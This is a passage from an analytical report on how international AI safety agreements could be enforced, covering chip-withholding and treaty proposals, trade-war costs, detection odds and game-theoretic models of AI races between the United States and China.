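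An import ban on goods that embody AI would be much harder to apply because officials would struggle to identify those goods, as with the Montreal Protocol's abandoned ban on products made with CFCs. Officials could instead assume that everything from an uncertified country embodies AI, an assumption that becomes more accurate as more companies use AI. But the penalty would then amount to a ban on nearly all trade with that country, which few governments would impose on a large economy.

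### Withholding chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower penalty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set and monitor safeguards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met those safeguards. Suppliers would reassess an excluded country if it later complied.

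Customs officers can identify a chip more easily than a car part designed with AI. The agreement would also cover very little trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that it would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 chips. New generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive, so a country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling.

This would threaten the United Arab Emirates with losing access to the advanced chips it already buys, but for China it would be mostly an offer, because American controls already block most of what it wants. Belfield also suggests chips that need regular electronic approval from another party to keep working. A supplier could then disable data centres that a country had already built, which would make the threat much stronger and the chips much less attractive to buy.

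### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. The institute argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations; OpenAI used roughly 5 × 10^24 for an open model in 2025. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

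The penalties fall mainly on countries that do not join. By default, members would refuse to sell them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Access to chips is therefore also a reward for joining, since members could keep buying and using them under supervision.

If one member suspects another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Except in emergencies, governments would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans.

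Under the draft, a government that takes protective action would have to state the conditions for ending it, and stop once they were met. This would reassure the target that complying ends the punishment, but the draft has no similar rule for sanctions. Members also promise not to retaliate against protective actions, but countries outside the agreement do not, so the draft, like Nordhaus's climate club, does not prevent them from retaliating.

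A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Canada could leave the Kyoto Protocol without giving up anything comparable. But a government determined to build superintelligence might ignore the rule, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

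The draft would be hardest to enforce against its two founders, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, though each would also gather its own intelligence. If one cheated, the other's obvious response would be to resume AI development, but a government that believed AI development could lead to extinction would not want to carry out that threat.

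Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. Each government could hold a switch that permanently shuts off the other's monitored chips, or both could place key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them after a breach. These penalties would hurt the violator without restarting the race.

| Proposal | Obligation | Threat | Who applies it | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Regulate civilian AI to international standards | Import bans, possibly chip export bans | Certified countries | Meet the standards and win certification |
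| Belfield | Apply the agency's safeguards | Loss of advanced chips | Chip-supplying countries | Comply and be reassessed |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and accept monitoring | Loss of chips and equipment, sanctions, force as a last resort | Members, under a council led by the US and China | Join, or show that the banned activity has stopped |

### Which enforcement measures recur?

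*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, including Scher and colleagues' draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Under the latter, regulators could seize illicit chips and fine data centres.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
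| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspections of suspected sites | 6 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Limits on non-members' access to cloud computing | 1 |

Most of the proposals explain how to check that members comply, but few include ways to pressure non-members. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, by contrast, countries join because they would lose trade by staying out. A non-member barred from buying chips could still rent them through the cloud unless cloud computing is also limited. Scher and colleagues would at first monitor the rented chips and could ban access later.

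The survey probably exaggerates this gap, because four of the eight proposals deal only with verification. It excludes penalties and responses to violations, so it cannot show how many of the plans include sanctions. It also excludes proposals that mainly concern institutions, and neither Belfield's plan nor Trager's is among the eight.

### Could a few countries act alone?

Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A single company dominates many steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Scher and colleagues think the two leading AI powers would be enough to start. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without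 other countries might last a couple of years. But they expect the two powers' influence to bring in nearly every other country, with sanctions available against reluctant ones.

The two claims are not equally strong. If China were a founder, an outsider would have no other large supplier of advanced AI or the hardware behind it, but if only the United States and its allies took part, it could turn to Chinese chips, open-weight models and China's new AI organisation. Coe's account of nuclear history suggests the same, as he attributes American success in stopping smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons to an understanding with the Soviet Union.

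A small coalition would also lose leverage over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, which a country could smuggle in or might already own. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips would encourage smuggling and domestic production, though he thought in 2024 that smuggling was small and that independence from foreign suppliers was years away. The smuggling estimates and Huawei's growing output since then make both judgments less convincing.

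Belfield also expects critics to call his agreement unfair by comparing it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some countries have nuclear weapons and forbids others. India never joined that treaty, partly for this reason, and later built nuclear weapons. A chip agreement would need the consent of only a few suppliers, but it would be easier to enforce if the countries where smugglers operate thought it was fair.

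### How a treaty looks from Beijing

China declared its opposition to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" in AI in October 2023, and Belfield's plan would look like both. His agency would grow out of a network of AI safety institutes created by the United States and its partners. China would have to accept the agency's monitoring to receive chips, which the United States and its partners could later withhold again. Belfield replies that his plan would at least offer China a way out of the existing controls, which is a fair point only if China believes that Washington would lift them.

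Chinese officials have already objected to the kind of hardware these plans rely on. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chips allowed tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied building in any such feature. Belfield suggests location checks and remote enforcement to prevent smuggling, and Scher and colleagues want their council to be able to disable chips remotely. If the Chinese government suspected hidden controls in ordinary chips, official controls would give it even more reason to build its own chips.

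Taiwan's role would be awkward too, because Belfield's plan needs its participation but Beijing does not accept it as a state. One precedent for a compromise is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a customs territory in January 2002, a few weeks after China.

Scher and colleagues' draft would treat China as an equal, with half the seats on the initial council. It would also restrict research on designing and making better AI chips, without promising members access to chipmaking equipment. China could therefore remain dependent on foreign suppliers for as long as the treaty lasted. The American government would have its own complaint, since Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead in AI among the plan's drawbacks.

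### Cooperation without threats

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement set no penalty for breaking that promise. Scher and colleagues suggest building on it in stages. The US and Chinese governments would first open direct lines between their AI and cybersecurity officials, warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential information about data centres, and would negotiate limits only later.

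The case for this approach depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose that leading alone is worth 10 to a government, falling behind costs it 10, and a catastrophe would cost it 200. If one country presses on, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and if both do, it is 13%. In the low-danger version, the chances are 2% and 2.6%. These invented numbers give the following expected payoffs:

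| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| High danger: hold back | 0 | −30 |
| High danger: press on | −10 | −26 |
| Low danger: hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Low danger: press on | 6 | −5.2 |

When the danger is high, each government wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will. This is a coordination game, and good verification might be enough to sustain an agreement. When the danger is low, each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, so an agreement would need a penalty worth more than 6.

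Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger could therefore make threats unnecessary. Threats might also make that evidence harder to accept. Chinese officials are less likely to be persuaded by an American warning about AI risk when it comes with a demand that would preserve an American lead, and they may reasonably wonder whether Washington believes the warning.

However, the nuclear promise is weak evidence that the two governments would also cooperate on limiting frontier AI, because neither had to give up anything it is known to have wanted. They may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the high-danger payoffs apply and the other believes the low-danger ones do, the doubtful government will keep developing frontier AI unless it faces a penalty, and the worried one will expect this and do the same.

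## Could trade penalties outweigh the gain from breaking an AI safety agreement?

In Barrett and Dannenberg's coalition model, a trade threat can work only if a trade war with all the other members would cost a country more than it gains by not cooperating. Economists have estimated what trade wars cost, but nobody knows what a country would gain by breaking an AI agreement. Trade penalties could probably deter a middle power from a modest breach, but probably not the United States or China if either expected the breach to bring a lasting lead.

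### What would a trade war cost?

The United States can absorb tariff disputes fairly easily. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimate that its 2025 tariffs, on net, left American consumption somewhere between 0.13% of GDP lower and 0.10% of GDP higher. The effect was small partly because most American exports to countries other than China met no retaliation, so a coalition that did retaliate would do more damage.

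Older forecasts of an all-out trade war between the United States and China give somewhat larger losses. In Bloomberg's worst case, the war would cut American GDP by 0.7% and Chinese GDP by 0.9%, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how much the US-China trade war could cost the world* (2019). The South China Morning Post's *US-China decoupling* reported a forecast by the US Chamber of Commerce and the research firm Rhodium Group that 25% tariffs on all trade between the two countries would cost the United States $190 billion a year by 2025. That is about 0.6% of American GDP. Both forecasts predate China's rare-earth controls, so they may be too low.

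If the United States raised tariffs steeply, China would lose a lot of sales there but a modest share of its income. Ning, Qin and Ma (2025) simulated a 30% rise in American tariffs in *A Quantitative Analysis of the US–China Trade Tension* and found that Chinese exports to the United States would fall by 59.1% for intermediate goods and 52.7% for final goods. But those exports were worth less than 3% of Chinese GDP in 2024, and China could sell some of the goods elsewhere.

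A middle power that trades mostly with one large neighbour has much more to lose. The Bank of Canada estimated in early 2025 that a 25% American tariff on all Canadian goods would lower Canada's output by almost 3% over two years if Canada retaliated.

The model's condition concerns a trade war with every member, which would cost more than a dispute with one partner. But in a 2018 review of earlier estimates, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare put the American loss from giving up all foreign trade at only 2% to 8% of GDP. Estimates for a world split into two blocs also vary widely. A study summarised by the Banque de France (2026) finds that ending all trade between a Western and an Eastern bloc would lower global consumption by about 0.8%. MoneyWeek's *What will the unravelling of US-China trade mean for the economy?* cites an International Monetary Fund projection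 of a 7% loss of global GDP in the long run.

### What would a breach be worth?

There is no comparable estimate of the gain from breaking an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers, but assumes a value for winning control because no evidence exists to measure it.

A breach that only let a country's companies sell a better product for a few months might be worth a fraction of 1% of GDP, and a trade war between the United States and China could cost either of them more than that. If the breach were worth 2% of GDP a year, the penalty would have to be closer to what Canada faced. At 10%, none of these trade losses would outweigh the gain. A government that expected lasting military dominance, or feared that a rival was about to get it, might accept almost any economic loss, as Iraq's government did under sanctions.

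The gain might also come all at once, while the penalty builds up over years. If a breach brought a one-time gain worth 10% of a year's GDP, a penalty of 3% a year would have to last more than three years to outweigh it, even if the other members were certain to impose it.

### Adding the chance of getting caught

The other members may miss a breach, or punish a country that did nothing wrong. Let G be the gain from a breach, T the penalty, p the chance that members catch and punish a breach, and q the chance that they punish a country that kept its promise. A country that breaks the agreement gains G and expects to lose pT. A country that complies still expects to lose qT. Complying is therefore at least as good when

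G ≤ (p − q) × T

Suppose the penalty is 3% of GDP a year, members catch half of all breaches, and they wrongly punish a compliant country 10% of the time. The penalty then deters only gains below 1.2% of GDP a year. At that rate, offsetting a one-time gain of 10% of GDP would take more than eight years, and the leverage behind the penalty might not last that long.

The table shows the largest gain that a penalty deters, as a percentage of GDP a year.

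| Penalty | Perfect detection | p = 0.9, q = 0.05 | p = 0.5, q = 0.1 | p = 0.2, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, a US–China trade war | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3%, Canada's dispute | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 7%, a full split into blocs | 7.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Larger penalties cannot fully make up for poor detection, because they also increase the losses from false accusations. If the penalty is 3% of GDP and a compliant country has a 10% chance of being wrongly penalized each year (q = 0.1), it expects to lose 0.3% of GDP a year and may decide not to join.

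### How high could p be?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about its use, or enforce limits on it. Software has distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against a government that disguises its work.

Even that accuracy might not justify a penalty. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary jobs, a country that ran 1,000 of them would set off about 50 false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate before anyone imposed sanctions. Monitoring electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but no published study gives the false-positive rate for using it to detect AI training, so q is unknown for that method.

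On-site inspections are possible now, but the tools that Ansari rates as most useful for a treaty are mostly the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches. These tools would take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely. Governments could require chipmakers to include them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that period might end between about 2032 and 2036.

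Finding secret data centres is a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually spot a site with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, software that analysed satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed the smaller ones. But if a government tried to hide its data centres, outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

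The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. Whether missing them matters depends on how much a secret project could achieve with them.

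Members could combine several detection methods. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one would detect it (p) would be 66%. If each also had a 5% chance of leading to a false accusation, the combined chance of a false accusation (q) would be about 14%. The gap between p and q would roughly double, from 0.25 to 0.51. The methods would not be fully independent, though, since a government that hid a building from satellites would probably also disguise its electricity use.

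Detection is also likely to get harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, in the long run, widely available hardware will probably be enough to develop superintelligence.

An agreement can sometimes deter cheating without catching most breaches, though. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 unless its rival detects this in time and restarts its own AI programme, in which case both race. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough, because the average payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 as well. If other countries added a trade penalty worth 1, a 22% chance would be enough, so trade penalties could help an agreement with weak verification. At these thresholds, however, a country that cheated anyway would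 still succeed 68% of the time without the trade penalty and 78% of the time with it.

### Could a country get too far ahead to punish?

The formula assumes that members can still punish a country after catching it breaking the agreement. But a country might expect its new AI systems to make it so powerful that the others would not dare penalize it, or that penalties would no longer hurt it.

Let w be the chance that a breach puts the country out of reach of punishment. The chance of punishment then falls from p to p(1 − w), while the chance that a compliant country is falsely accused stays at q. With p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and w = 0.5, a penalty of 3% of GDP deters only gains below 0.45% of GDP. If w is 0.8, a country that cheats is no more likely to be penalized than one that complies, so no trade penalty, however large, will deter it.

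*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it deeply uncertain whether AI can technically give a country that kind of lead, but warns that fear of such a lead could tempt rivals to start a preventive conflict. Governments' beliefs about it therefore matter even if they are wrong.

A temporary lead may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a weaker country that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes its rival after 12 months if the rival does nothing. But the rival resumes development when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced level first. The cheating country would have to use its lead before then.

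The time available to respond also shrinks as countries add computing power. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, even during the pause. On that assumption, a country that starts cheating after 12 months of compliance would overtake its rival in 8.6 months, and one that starts after 24 months would do so in 5.7. A country with as much computing power as its rival but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. A penalty as slow as the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would arrive too late.

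A country could also leave openly. Other countries would certainly know, but knowing might not help them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first country to break it the smallest increase in its chance of winning. An agreement that only checks how countries use their chips leaves the chips in place, which makes a sudden exit easier. Good verification can still make the agreement more stable by keeping any country from building a large lead before it leaves, which reduces both G and w in the formula.

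Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a different threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI would expect rivals to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. Because sabotage would come before the project succeeded, it could work against a country that expected success to put it beyond punishment. But it depends on rivals detecting the project in time, and a false accusation could start a war.

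### When do countries race, and when do they hold back?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman introduced an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team can cut safety precautions to move faster, and the winner's precautions determine the risk of disaster. The danger grows when there are more teams, when teams dislike the idea of a rival winning, and when they know more about each other's progress. Inspections to verify an agreement could therefore add to the danger by showing each government how far ahead or behind it was.

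*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse for a team than total defeat by its rival, whereas the earlier model assumed it could be no worse. Two countries each choose whether to race or pause, and if a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI.

The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires. All values are scaled so that a safe victory is worth 1.

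| Cost of losing control | Gain from racing while the rival pauses | Penalty needed if p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 | About 0 | About 0 |

Suppose a government values a safe victory at 20% of a year's GDP. If it does not worry about losing control of AI, the penalty has to be worth almost 10% of GDP to deter it from cheating. If it thinks losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, 3.6% is enough. If it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, it has no reason to cheat on a rival that is pausing, even without a penalty.

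A country may still race if it doubts that its rival will pause. In the same example, a country pauses alone only if it thinks losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries pausing and both countries racing are stable outcomes. A government in that range needs a threat less than it needs convincing evidence that its rival has stopped.

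The country that is behind is harder to keep in a joint pause than the leader. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, it will keep to the pause once the harm from losing control reaches 0.4. The other country will do so only once that harm reaches 2.8. An agreement might therefore have to offer the weaker country something, such as a share of the benefits from AI.

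Other papers disagree about which situation governments are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that governments care most about their capability relative to rivals, because defeat seems immediate and losing control of AI seems distant. Under that assumption, each government cuts safety to the minimum. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust problem, because racing increases the risks of both a great-power war and a loss of control.

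I find the trust argument persuasive for a government that accepts its estimate of the danger, but there is little evidence that the American or Chinese government does. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as signs that fear is rising, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Governments that do fear the technology could reassure each other by taking steps that are hard to fake. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses ways the United States could do this, including commitments it would lose a lot by breaking and rules that require AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Shared safety work could also help. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to keep the agreement through month 18.9 of the pause. If the weaker country also matches the leader's safety research and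 lets others verify it, the agreement can last through month 25.5.

However, an agreement is harder to enforce if governments think a race would probably end in disaster, because they will not want to answer a breach by racing. In a scenario Gan uses, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A trade penalty could help because a government can impose it without making AI more dangerous.

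### Who could punish the United States or China?

The United States and China could punish each other through trade, but both have already used some of that power. Chinese exports to the United States fell by 20% in 2025, according to Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy*, which leaves less trade to threaten. China can still restrict rare earths, and the United States could respond with financial sanctions. Both are larger threats than a tariff, but if a government already expects to face them in other disputes, they give it less reason to keep an AI agreement.

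Other countries have so far been reluctant to punish the United States. Most did not retaliate in 2025, even though its tariffs hurt their exporters. They might react more strongly to an AI project they considered dangerous, but they would need to agree that it was dangerous and share the cost of responding.

Middle powers control supplies that the United States could not quickly replace, including Dutch EUV machines, Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory chips. If these countries stopped supplying a government that broke an agreement, they would reduce its gain from the breach as well as its income. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a country that received no new chips would have half the computing power it otherwise would after six months, and a quarter after a year.

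That threat would be hard to carry out. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, Micron would still make memory in the United States, and ASML needs American parts. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection. TSMC would lose many of its largest customers in a halt, and Washington could respond by restricting the technology that all these companies use. The suppliers would be more likely to act if the United States had openly broken an agreement they had signed, and they had promised in advance to act together.

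The same coalition has less to threaten China with, because its members already withhold EUV machines and many advanced chips. It could restrict older equipment and servicing, or close its markets to Chinese goods. The Banque de France summary suggests that bans and other non-tariff barriers would do more harm than tariffs, because tariffs raise revenue that partly compensates consumers. Bans would also cost the coalition more, so they would be harder to keep in place for the years that deterrence might require.
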